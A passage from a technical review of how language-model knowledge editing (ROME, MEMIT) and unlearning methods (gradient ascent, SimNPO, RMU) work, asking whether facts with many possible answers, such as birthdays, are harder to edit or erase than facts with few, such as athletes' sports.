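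$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The relation does not appear in this formula. Michael Jordan has the same key whether the edit concerns his sport or his birthday.

The relation and the new object $o_*$ come in when ROME looks for the new value. It searches by gradient descent for a vector $z$ that makes the model give the new answer when $z$ replaces the layer's output at the end of the subject's name:

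$$v_* = \operatorname*{argmin}_z \; \Big[ -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \; + \; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big) \Big]$$

Here $p$ is the edit prompt, and $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place. The first term rewards the new answer. The second measures how much the model's predictions change on the prompt $p'$, "[subject] is a", to discourage changes in what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. The search doesn't change any weights.

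The last step writes the pair into the matrix. Let $C$ be the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over keys that the layer produces on ordinary text, which records how heavily that text uses each direction. Then

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The change is rank-one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. It has this form because the new matrix must return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ while keeping the squared error on the old memories as small as possible. If $K$ and $V$ hold the old keys and values, and $W$ was already the best fit, then $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. Adding the new requirement with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives $W_{\text{new}}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(W_{\text{new}} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, where $C = KK^{\top}$, and the requirement that $W_{\text{new}}k_*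 = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$.

For any other key $k$, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

$$W_{\text{new}}k = Wk + \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a key perpendicular to $C^{-1}k_*$. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, describe $C^{-1}k_*$ as the "unskewed" direction of the new key.

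### An edit in two dimensions

Suppose that keys and values have two entries instead of thousands, and that the entries of a value are scores for basketball and baseball. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so that ordinary text uses the first entry of the key more heavily than the second. Jordan's key is $(1,1)$, and the layer returns $(1,0)$, or basketball. A teammate with the key $(3,1)$ gets $(3,0)$, also basketball. The cosine similarity of the two keys is 0.89, where 1 would mean that they point the same way.

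To move Jordan to baseball, set $v_* = (0,1)$. The output has to change by $(-1,1)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_* = 1.25$, the update is

$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Jordan's key now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The teammate's key returns $(1.6, 1.4)$, so basketball still scores higher for him, but its lead has shrunk from 3 to 0.2, and a second edit of the same kind could change the answer.

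Without $C$, the update would be $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$, which would give the teammate $(1,2)$ and make him a baseball player too. But including $C$ moves the damage towards keys that ordinary text seldom produces. A subject with the key $(0,1)$ receives 80% of Jordan's change with $C$ and 50% without it.

In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after plain fine-tuning. These tests only compare two candidate answers, so the doubts raised earlier about editing benchmarks apply to them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also weakens the reasoning behind the choice of layer, because it found that the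 layer where this kind of tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to the layer where an edit works best. However, ROME's algebra doesn't depend on the tracing and would apply to any layer's matrix.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeated edits accumulate in one matrix. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to write thousands of facts at once.

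The first difference is that MEMIT solves for all the edits together. Put the new keys in a matrix $K_1$, and let $R$ hold the gap between each wanted value and what the old matrix returns. The change to the matrix is then

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ on ordinary text, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how much the old memories count. ROME forces the new value to come out exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimises the total error over old and new memories, so an individual edit can fall short.

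The second difference is that MEMIT spreads each edit across several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the vector $z_i$ that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the hidden state at the subject's last token after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and $z_i$, layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step, because changing one layer alters the input of the next.

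After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one 98.9% of the time, or 88.6% with reworded prompts. For similar subjects, it rated the right answer as more likely 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left all three figures at about 50%, the same as choosing between the two answers at random.

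Edits worked better for some relations than for others, so Meng and colleagues tested whether mixing relations made edits more or less successful. They paired relations and edited up to 700 facts together, half from each relation. The four pairs covered every combination of similar and different kinds of subject and object. One pair combined people's citizenship with countries' official languages, and another combined people's citizenship with the places where they work. In all four pairs, the success rate for the mixture was close to the average of the rates for the two relations edited separately.

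How hard a relation is to edit therefore seems to depend on the relation itself, not on which other kinds of fact are edited with it. If this holds more widely, editing birthdays and sports in one batch should not make the harder relation easier to edit or the easier one harder. But the experiment compared kinds of entity without systematically varying the number of possible answers or their predictability, and it stopped at 700 facts, well below what MEMIT can store.

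### Unlearning by changing the output

Most unlearning methods train the whole model to minimise a sum of two losses. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,[\ell_f(y\mid x)] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\,[\ell_r(y\mid x)]$$

where $F$ and $R$ are the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda$ now sets how much the retain set counts. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to answer $y$. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

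**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by minimizing the forget loss $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which lowers the probability of the old answer. It uses no retain loss; **gradient difference** adds one. In both methods, the forget loss has no lower bound because the logarithm of a probability goes to negative infinity as the probability approaches zero.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on a benchmark of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. When the model was made to forget two authors, it stayed useful, but a statistical test could still distinguish it from a model that had never seen them. With 10 or 20 authors, the models that passed the test were nearly useless, and some produced strings of repeated words. Gradient difference did more damage to knowledge closer to the forgotten authors. Answers about the other invented authors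 suffered most, then answers about real authors, while general knowledge hardly changed.

Later losses put a brake on the process. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a loss, NPO, that compares the model's current probability for the old answer with its probability before unlearning, and pushes less as the gap widens. Fan and colleagues objected that this gives every fact the same initial push, even if the model barely knew it. Their replacement, **SimNPO**, drops the comparison. Using the form given in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), with $s$ for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the loss is

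$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log \sigma(-\beta s - \gamma)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, $\beta$ controls the sharpness of the penalty and $\gamma$ is a margin. Differentiating the loss shows that training pushes down each answer with a weight of $2\sigma(\beta s + \gamma)$. To keep the arithmetic simple, set $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, and treat each answer as one token. The weight is then about 0.95 for an answer with a probability of 90%, 0.5 at one in three, and 0.005 at one in 365.

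SimNPO's updates nearly stop once the probability of the correct birthday has fallen to chance, but they continue at half strength when the probability of an athlete's correct sport has fallen to chance. The right stopping point depends on the number of possible answers, which the loss does not take into account. This matters little for birthdays, because chance is 1/365, which is already close to zero. With three possible sports, chance is 1/3, and driving the probability to zero goes well past forgetting, because a model that will name any sport except basketball for a basketball player still holds information about him.

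**Training on "I don't know"** replaces the answers in the forget set with refusals, then trains the model on them and the retain set with the ordinary loss. Maini and colleagues used about 100 versions of the refusal. The target is at least the same for every kind of fact. But the loss raises the probability of the refusal without specifically penalising the old answer, so "basketball" can remain the most likely of the sports. By the strict definition, the method therefore suppresses the fact. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) makes the same criticism more bluntly, arguing that the model learns a new response template and keeps the original knowledge.

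### Unlearning by disturbing activations

**RMU**, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works inside the network. It picks a layer and a fixed random direction $u$, then trains the model so that text from the forget set always produces roughly the same meaningless vector there. As *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives it, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x)\big\|^2$$

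where $h(x)$ is the activation at that layer, $c$ sets the length of the random vector and $\alpha$ weights the retain set. The later layers don't lose their ability to read facts, but they no longer receive anything they can use. The second term holds the activations on the retain set where they were.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the first term in two. Leaving aside a constant factor, for $m$ activations $h_j$ with mean $\bar h$,

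$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \|h_j - cu\|^2 = \|\bar h - cu\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \|h_j - \bar h\|^2$$

The first part moves the average to the random target. The second penalises every difference between the activations, including those unrelated to the fact to be removed.

Researchers tested unlearning on 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on these facts, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 people while keeping their majors. RMU reduced accuracy on the occupations to close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19%. The researchers' method, PINT, kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. It penalises only the statistical dependence between an activation and the token that follows, so the activations for different people can stay different.

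Occupations and majors in this test had the same number of possible answers, so answer-set size can't explain why RMU destroyed the majors. But they also shared the subject. The result looks like the damage that the geometric account predicts for edits, though RMU is a crude test of that account because it overwrites activations wholesale.

### Where the type of fact comes in

Like the simpler associative update, ROME's formula has no term for the number of possible answers. If editing a sport and editing a birthday give different results, the difference must come from the key, the search for the value, or how the rest of the network uses that value.

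The key does not encode the relation, which causes problems when several edits concern the same subject. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a benchmark with about five related facts for each of 4,503 subjects, and compared several edits to one subject with the same number spread over different subjects. On three models of up to 7 billion parameters, ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET did clearly worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning and two other methods performed about the same in both conditions, but they were less effective to begin with.

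To find the cause, Duan and colleagues ran sequences of edits in which the first and last edits either shared a subject or did not. When they shared one, the first edit scored much lower by the end. In GPT-J, the keys for two facts about the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1.

This has to go wrong because a matrix can't return two different outputs for the same input. If MEMIT receives two edits with identical keys in one batch, the least-squares solution can at best return the average of the two target values, so each edit gets half of its intended change and half of the other's. If the edits are made one after the other, the second sets a new value for the key, and nothing in the search for that value requires it to preserve the first edit.

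This is one way a fact's connections can matter even though the formulas don't include them. Correcting a stranger's birthday takes one edit, but moving an athlete to another sport may also mean changing his team, league and position, and all of those edits compete for one key. The number of correct answers also matters. MEMIT explicitly rejects any batch that gives one subject two different objects for the same relation, so it can't add two new neighbours to a country at once.

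The relation affects the edit through the search for the value. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that the edited relation can be identified from the matrix that ROME produces, although the key contains no information about it. The number of possible answers can indirectly affect the search, because the search starts from the probability the model already gives the new object. One of three sports may start with a fair probability, while one of 365 dates usually starts with a very low one and needs a larger change. MEMIT also limits the size of the change, on GPT-J to three-quarters of the length of the vector it is changing, so an object that needs a large change could reach the limit.

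ROME's second term may work in the opposite direction. It keeps the model's continuation of "Michael Jordan is a" close to the original, which is quite likely "basketball player". The term would then resist a change to his sport but not to his birthday. This can't fully explain any difference between editing the two facts, because MEMIT also had difficulty with athletes' sports and its published objective has no such term.

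Once the new value is in place, the rest of the network must turn it into an answer. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, examined this stage in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B after edits by ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt. They split the log-probability of an answer into contributions from each layer's attention and MLP, and subtracted the contributions before the edit from those after it. With all four methods, most of the promotion of the new answer came from attention in the middle and later layers. Attention and MLPs in the middle layers together suppressed the old answer.

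In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT changed the MLPs of layers 13 to 17, but the new answer gained most of its support from attention, whose weights MEMIT does not change. An edit can therefore store a suitable value and still fail if later attention heads don't retrieve it. Relations probably differ in this respect, since a linear map was much better at switching an athlete's sport than a person's father. Cao and colleagues did not break down their results by relation, so retrieval by attention is only a possible cause of such differences.

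Their scores show that edits damage other facts about the edited subject more than unrelated facts. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL scored 0.86 for preserving unrelated facts, but only 0.27 for preserving other facts about the same subject. Llama 2 7B scored 0.91 and 0.53. Part of the gap probably reflects a harder same-subject test, since the two scores come from different datasets and GPT-2 XL scored only 0.39 on that test when the new fact was put in the prompt, which changes no weights. Still, one would expect this pattern from a key that identifies only the subject.

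Attention may also explain why an edit can fail to carry over to questions about the relation itself. In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) made thousands of edits to GPT-2 XL, such as giving Lyon a new twin city. They then asked the model for the relation between each subject and its new object. After ROME edits, the new object led the old one by 98 percentage points on average, but the correct relation led by only 0.17 points. When they traced how the model used the relation words, they found that attention layers mattered as well as MLPs.

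## Do edits fail more often when a relation has many possible answers?

In the experiments that come closest to testing this, an edit nearly always works on the prompt used to make it, whether the relation has two possible objects or 400. Relations with few and many possible objects differ more when researchers change many facts at once, ask about the new fact in another format, or try to bring the old answer back. Guessing explains part of each difference, because a random answer is more likely to be right when there are few possible answers.

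### Two possible answers against 400

*Behemoth*, a January 2026 paper by Iofinova and Alistarh, comes closest to a controlled test. They trained a 31-million-parameter model from scratch, entirely on invented facts such as "subject 125, relation 2, object 48". Each subject has six relations. Subjects, relations and objects never share a token, so the model can't use shared tokens to guess an answer.

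The researchers built three versions of the data. The first has independent facts with 400 possible objects. The second has the two linked binary relations and four relations that still have 400 possible objects. The third adds nested facts, such as "Mary works at Acme, Acme is in Springfield, Mary lives in Springfield". Each of the 400 objects points to one of 40 further objects, and the training data include all three facts. The researchers chose the number of subjects so that the model could only just learn the facts: 120,000 for the independent facts, 170,000 for the linked ones and 80,000 for the nested ones.

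They edited mostly by fine-tuning on a mixture of new facts and old facts that had to stay the same. In some runs they limited the rank of the change to each weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. Unrestricted fine-tuning of this model allows a rank of up to 256. For single edits they also tried ROME.

| Task | 400 random objects | Two linked binary relations | Nested facts |
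|---|---|---|---|
| Change one fact | Rank 32 is enough; ROME fails about 5% of the time | Similar; ROME always works | Always works |
| Make the same change to ten facts | Rank 32 is enough | Similar | Always works |
| Make ten different changes | Needs rank 64 | Similar | Needs rank 64 |
| Give every subject the same object | Works for nearly all subjects | Mostly works, better at higher rank | Nearly complete only at full rank; about 70% at rank 32 |
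| Effect on the dependent fact | No dependent fact | ROME changes it 90% of the time | Almost never changes |

The fourth task, forgetting a relation, did by far the most damage. With 400 random objects, the model's accuracy on everything else fell from 95% to between 70% and 80%. This surprised Iofinova and Alistarh, because the model could have left its stored facts alone and learned to output one object whenever a question named that relation. Training on 5% of the subjects changed the answers for almost all the rest, so the model did learn something general, but the change damaged its other knowledge more than they expected.

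### Why an inaccurate edit can still succeed

ROME failed on about 5% of single edits when the relation had 400 possible objects and on none when it had two. With two objects, an edit that only suppresses the old answer still succeeds, because the new answer is the only one left. This is a simpler explanation for the difference than large answer sets making editing harder.

Suppose an edit dislodges the old answer with probability $d$ and puts the intended answer in its place with probability $p$. In the remaining $d-p$ of cases the old answer has gone but nothing definite has replaced it, and the model picks at random among the other $N-1$ objects. The measured success rate is then

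$$s = p + \frac{d-p}{N-1}$$

If ROME always removes the old answer, plants the right one 95% of the time, and otherwise picks at random from the remaining objects, it will score 100% with two objects, 97.5% with three and 95.0% with 400. The table reports the same scores for two and 400 objects. The number of possible answers could therefore explain the five-point gap even if ROME was equally precise on both kinds of fact. This doesn't prove that it was, and the results are averages over only three runs.

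For someone who only wants the model to give the new answer, this is still an advantage of small answer sets, but it disappears quickly as the set grows. With three sports, half of the misplaced edits give the new answer by chance, but almost none do with 365 birthdays.

### Ten different answers are harder than one

*Behemoth* provides a better comparison, between ten edits that all make the same change and ten that each make a different one. Both sets use the same model and the same relation with the same 400 objects, so they differ only in the variety of the old and new answers. A rank-32 update was enough for the identical changes, but the different ones needed rank 64. Raising the rank also further reduced the model's accuracy on other facts.

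The associative account of storage predicts a difference in this direction. In that account, an edit to subject $z$ adds $(u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}})\,e_z^{\top}$ to the weights. If ten edits all swap the same pair of answers, their sum is

$$(u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}})\Big(\sum_z e_z\Big)^{\!\top}$$

which has rank one however many subjects it covers. Ten different swaps can need rank ten. In general, $m$ edits to a relation with $N$ objects need a rank of at most

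$$\min(m,\; N-1)$$

because the differences between $N$ answer vectors span at most $N-1$ directions. Moving 64 athletes between three sports takes rank two at most, whereas correcting 64 birthdays could take rank 64.

At best, the formula explains only the ordering, because the measured ranks are much higher than it requires. Rank 32 was the lowest that Iofinova and Alistarh tried, so the identical changes may need a lower rank. When they fine-tuned without a rank limit, a single edit moved the weights in fewer than 40 effective directions, but ten identical edits used far more, much as ten different ones did. Still, a large answer set could plausibly make a batch of edits harder in this way, even though each edit is easy alone.

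### What else differed in *Behemoth*

The model with 400 possible objects and the model with two differ in more than the number of answers and the predictability of the facts. They learned different numbers of subjects, and one started at 95% accuracy and the other at 98%. Using separate models may also matter in itself. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that, with the data and the unlearning methods held fixed, models whose internal representations overlap less lose fewer of the facts they should keep.

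Two of the tasks also change with the number of possible objects. One needs ten different old answers and ten different new ones, which a relation with two objects can't supply. The other gives every subject the same object, which changes nearly all the answers when there are 400 objects but only about half when there are two. A model unchanged by the training would give the target object for about 50% of subjects in the binary relation, compared with 0.25% in the 400-object relation.

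At $\log_2 N$ bits for each independent fact, the 120,000 subjects with six random relations carry about 6.2 million bits, and the 170,000 subjects with linked relations carry about 6.0 million. The two models were therefore about equally full, so the difference in fullness is only a small possible confound.

A clean test would be easy to build with the same software. Researchers could train one model on six independent relations with, say, 2, 3, 20, 100, 365 and 400 possible objects, using the same subjects and number of repetitions for each. They could then edit each relation in turn and correct the results for guessing.

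### What happened to the dependent facts

The linked relations agree for every subject in the training data, so a thorough edit to one should change both. ROME changed the first relation every time and the second 90% of the time. Fine-tuning also sometimes changed one relation without the other, depending on which layers the researchers trained.

The difference was larger when the model was trained to forget the first relation. Low-rank fine-tuning often removed the second relation too. Unrestricted fine-tuning left the second relation almost intact, so anyone could still work out the "forgotten" answer from it. The unrestricted update had apparently changed the model's answers about the first relation without removing the information.

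With nested facts, the dependent answer almost never changed. If Mary moved to another company, the model still placed her in the old company's city. The model seems to have memorised her city separately, and the bit counts support this. If it had worked out the nested facts from the others, its 80,000 subjects would carry only about 4.1 million bits, well below what the other two models held. If it memorised every nested fact, the total is about 6.7 million, close to the others. Training on 120,000 subjects for five times as long didn't help much either, with accuracy reaching only 85% on the direct facts and 88% on the nested ones.

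### Three sports against open-ended facts

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited real facts in the much larger models Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They used two datasets, CounterFact and the list of 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players that Google DeepMind's team had used. Duan and colleagues count 21,919 records covering 32 relations in CounterFact. These relations therefore vary in how many answers they have, but the dataset as a whole is far more open-ended than a choice of three sports.

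In the main tasks, Guo and colleagues changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes to one of the two others, or replaced the answers to 16 or 64 CounterFact facts with false ones. In another task, they changed the sport of all the players of one sport to golf. They always edited by fine-tuning, and varied which parts of the network could change. In some runs they trained only the "fact lookup" layers, the early MLPs that add an athlete's attributes to the vector for his name. In others they trained the components picked out by causal tracing (the noise-and-restore procedure that Meng and colleagues used to choose a layer for ROME), the whole network, or random parts of it.

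On the training prompts, the choice made almost no difference for athletes or CounterFact, and fine-tuning produced the new answers nearly every time. In tuning runs on Gemma 7B, for example, with the best settings, the model gave the new answer to the 16 CounterFact facts at least 99.9% of the time and preserved about 98% of the other facts. This test is too easy to show whether open-ended facts are harder to edit.

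The edits' results differed when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions instead. When the edits changed individual athletes' sports, editing the lookup layers led the model to choose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than any other approach did. Lookup edits also did best on CounterFact, both in multiple choice and with reworded prompts. But most approaches did about equally well when the edits changed all the athletes in one sport to golf. One rule is enough for that task ("basketball players play golf"), whereas editing individual athletes requires the model to treat them differently from their teammates. *Behemoth* has the same contrast between ten identical edits and ten different ones.

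The multiple-choice questions for athletes and CounterFact both had four options, so guessing would give 25% on each. This makes the two sets of scores easier to compare, but choosing from four options is much easier than answering an open-ended question.

The two datasets differ in other ways. The athletes all share one relation, and the prompt included a worked example about Tiger Woods. Guo and colleagues kept only CounterFact facts to which a model already gave a probability above 50%. They also had to find the lookup layers differently. For the athletes, they trained classifiers to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest, roughly layers 2 to 8. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they measured which MLPs contributed most to the later components that extract the answer. A weaker result on CounterFact could mean that the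 facts were harder to edit or that the researchers found the wrong layers.

Later work has not settled whether the choice of layers explains the gain. *LACUNA* (2026) cites evidence that the success of editing and unlearning doesn't come from targeting the parameters identified by methods for locating facts. It also argues that checking one such method against another is circular, and offers a testbed in which experimenters choose where a fact will be stored before the model learns it.

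### Removing a sport altogether

Guo and colleagues also tried to make the models forget that basketball players play basketball, without replacing it with another sport. The forget loss was $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sport. In all cases, the models kept at least 98% accuracy on the other athletes.

| Parts trained | Still answers "basketball" | Still picks basketball in multiple choice |
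|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole network | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Attribution patching (a faster relative of causal tracing) | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |

Editing the components chosen by attribution patching appeared to work perfectly on the original prompt. However, the model still got three-quarters of the answers right in multiple choice, so the edit had mostly stopped it from answering when asked in one particular way. Editing the lookup layers worked best. Training the whole network came fairly close, and the lookup layers had a larger advantage over methods that choose components by their effect on the output.

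The 11% is hard to interpret because it is below the 25% expected from guessing. Every athlete in this test played basketball, so a model that avoided the word "basketball" would score zero even if it retained no information about any of the athletes. Distinguishing avoidance from leftover knowledge would require asking the same question about people who are not in the model's training data.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

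When the facts in a test have a mixture of answers, there is a simple way to allow for guessing. Suppose a model still knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses evenly among $N$ objects for the rest. Its accuracy $a$ will be

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{N}$$

and solving for $k$ gives the chance-corrected score:

$$k = \frac{a - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

If the possible answers are three equally common sports, guessing scores 33%, so a model that scores 33% after unlearning has a corrected score of zero. With 400 possible answers, the same score means the model retains about a third of the facts.

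Guo and colleagues saw this in a test where they switched off weights instead of retraining them. Switching off the weights picked by causal tracing brought accuracy on a selected group of athletes down to 0%, while switching off weights in the lookup layers, or anywhere in the network, brought it to about 33%. The 0% result has a corrected score of −50%, because the model avoids the right sport more reliably than it could by guessing. Unlearning should bring accuracy to 33%, the level of guessing, but an edit should bring it to 0%, since the model should then give another sport.

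The correction also affects how to interpret their relearning test. They retrained each edited model on the true answers for half of the edited facts, then tested it on the other half. Leaving aside what such a test can prove, the raw results differ greatly between the two datasets. The table also includes an attack on Gemma 2 in which they optimised the end of the prompt to recover the old answers.

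| Test on held-out facts | Accuracy | Possible answers | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes, retrained after causal-tracing edits | Up to 63% | 3 | Up to 45% |
| Athletes, retrained after lookup edits | About 20% | 3 | About −20% |
| CounterFact, retrained after any edit | At most 7% | Many | At most 7% |
| Athletes, optimised prompt after causal-tracing edits | Over 60% | 3 | Over 40% |
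| Athletes, optimised prompt after lookup edits | Under 40% | 3 | Under 10% |

Athletes' sports seem to come back nine times as readily as CounterFact facts without the correction, and six to seven times as readily with it. The remaining gap doesn't necessarily mean that the open-ended facts were erased. Retraining on some basketball players can restore the model's general use of its stored information about basketball, which then helps with other basketball players. CounterFact facts from different relations have much less in common, so retraining on some should help less with others. Guo and colleagues concluded that relearning was too weak a test for CounterFact. It was plainly invalid for the task that changed the sport of a whole group of athletes to golf, where every model recovered 100%, because half of the basketball players are enough to teach the rule for the rest.

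The 20% for lookup edits is lower than guessing would give, which suggests that the false sports were still partly in place after retraining. Lookup edits had a large advantage over causal tracing, but training the whole network, or even random parts of it, worked nearly as well as training the lookup layers.

Probes gave the clearest evidence that old answers survive inside an edited model. Guo and colleagues trained classifiers to read the sport from each layer's activations for unedited athletes, then applied them to the edited ones. After edits guided by causal tracing, the classifiers could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. They recovered it least well after lookup edits, though on Gemma 2 they did about as poorly after the whole network was trained. The researchers could run this test only on the sports, because a classifier needs a few categories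 with many examples of each, which makes probes much harder to use for a relation like birthday.

### Where the correction goes wrong

The formula assumes that all the answers are equally common. If 80% of the athletes played one sport, a model with no information about any athlete could score 80% by always naming that sport. Under the formula, this score would imply that the model had learned 70% of the facts. Replacing $1/N$ with the accuracy of the best guess that ignores the subject corrects this.

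The corrected score also misses partial knowledge, which is a bigger problem for open-ended relations. Suppose a model has lost a person's birthday but still knows the month. It will guess the date correctly about one time in 30, for a corrected score of roughly 3%, even though it has kept $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ of the original 8.5 bits. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting for a birthday than for a sport, where little partial knowledge is possible.

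Small answer sets have the opposite problem, because luck makes the results noisier. If a model guesses among three sports for 32 athletes, the typical error in its accuracy is about 8 percentage points, and correcting for chance raises that to more than 12. A model guessing among 400 objects will nearly always score close to zero.

### What average scores hide

Large benchmarks could in principle compare many relations at once. *UniEdit* has 311,142 edits from Wikidata, an open database of facts, covering 1,770 relations in 25 subject areas. Editing methods were about equally reliable in every area. They generalised better in the natural sciences and humanities than in the social and applied sciences, a difference the researchers attribute to the models' training text. These results are little help in judging whether the number of possible answers matters, because every area mixes relations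 of many kinds. Astronomy, for example, includes both the constellation that contains a nebula, which has 88 possible answers, and the diameter of a telescope, which has no fixed list of answers.

Researchers could make a better comparison by regrouping the benchmark's edits by relation and by type of answer. About 29,000 of the edits have a quantity as the answer and about 27,000 have a date or time, which are among the most open-ended types of answer. *UniEdit* doesn't report separate scores for these types.

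Studies of this question would have to compare the results with what the model could do before the edit. *UniEdit* counts many answers as correct if they are among the model's five most likely predictions, and some of its questions are about whether two things are the same, where the answer is always yes. On its test of generalisation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.8% before any edit and 51.4% after edits by ROME. The edits did not improve the score, although the 51.4% would look like partial success without the earlier figure.

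An average can also depend heavily on which relations have the most edits in a test. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) shows this in models that store a graph of facts rather than text. One method's rate of successful and safe edits was somewhere between 33% and 41% when every edit had equal weight, but about 52% when every relation did. CounterFact's average over 32 relations may be just as sensitive to its mix of relations.

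### Two relations with many answers and opposite results

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports results by relation for a method that removes memorised material in general rather than chosen facts. The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Directions that many inputs use have high curvature on average. A direction that matters for one memorised passage may have very high curvature for that passage, but it hardly affects other inputs, so its average curvature over about 20 million tokens is low. The researchers removed the low-curvature directions from three late layers of OLMo 2 7B.

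The model almost stopped reciting memorised text, with exact matches falling from 99.9% to 3.4%. It kept 95% to 106% of its original score on tests of logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on questions that required it to recall facts. The open-ended format itself didn't cause this drop. The model's score on TriviaQA's quiz questions fell from 78% to 65%, but only from 76% to 72% when it could read a relevant article.

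Across 26 factual relations, the average score dropped from 75% to 64%, but the losses were very uneven. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. Both relations have many possible answers. There are roughly 200 countries, nearly all with a different largest city, and the dataset these relations come from, collected by Hernandez and colleagues, contains 287 chief executives. That difference is too small to plausibly explain why accuracy fell so much more on one relation than on the other.

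Merullo and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency, since the relations that survived tend to be those whose subjects and objects often appear together in training data. This evidence is also indirect, because their rough stand-in for frequency was to order the relations by how readily an earlier OLMo model had formed a linear map for each. Chief executives also change, so the training data may contain several answers for one company. And removing flat directions is blunt and might not resemble an edit to a single fact. But the result counts against any simple rule that facts become fragile when there are many possible answers.

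### Uncertain words and long answers

The best recent opposing evidence comes from *DynEdit* (2026), which looks at individual tokens instead of relations. Before each edit, the researchers measured the entropy of the model's prediction for every token of the new answer, which is how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens. Tokens with higher entropy were consistently harder to edit.

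We would expect this if open-ended answers made edits harder, since a model that hasn't learned the answer is more uncertain about a date than about a sport. But entropy measures the model's uncertainty, not the number of possible answers. A model that assigns high probability to one wrong birthday has low entropy, although 364 other dates are possible. The low-entropy tokens in these experiments were also mostly words like prepositions and pronouns, which are easy to predict from grammar alone, so the experiments partly compare words like "of" with people's names.

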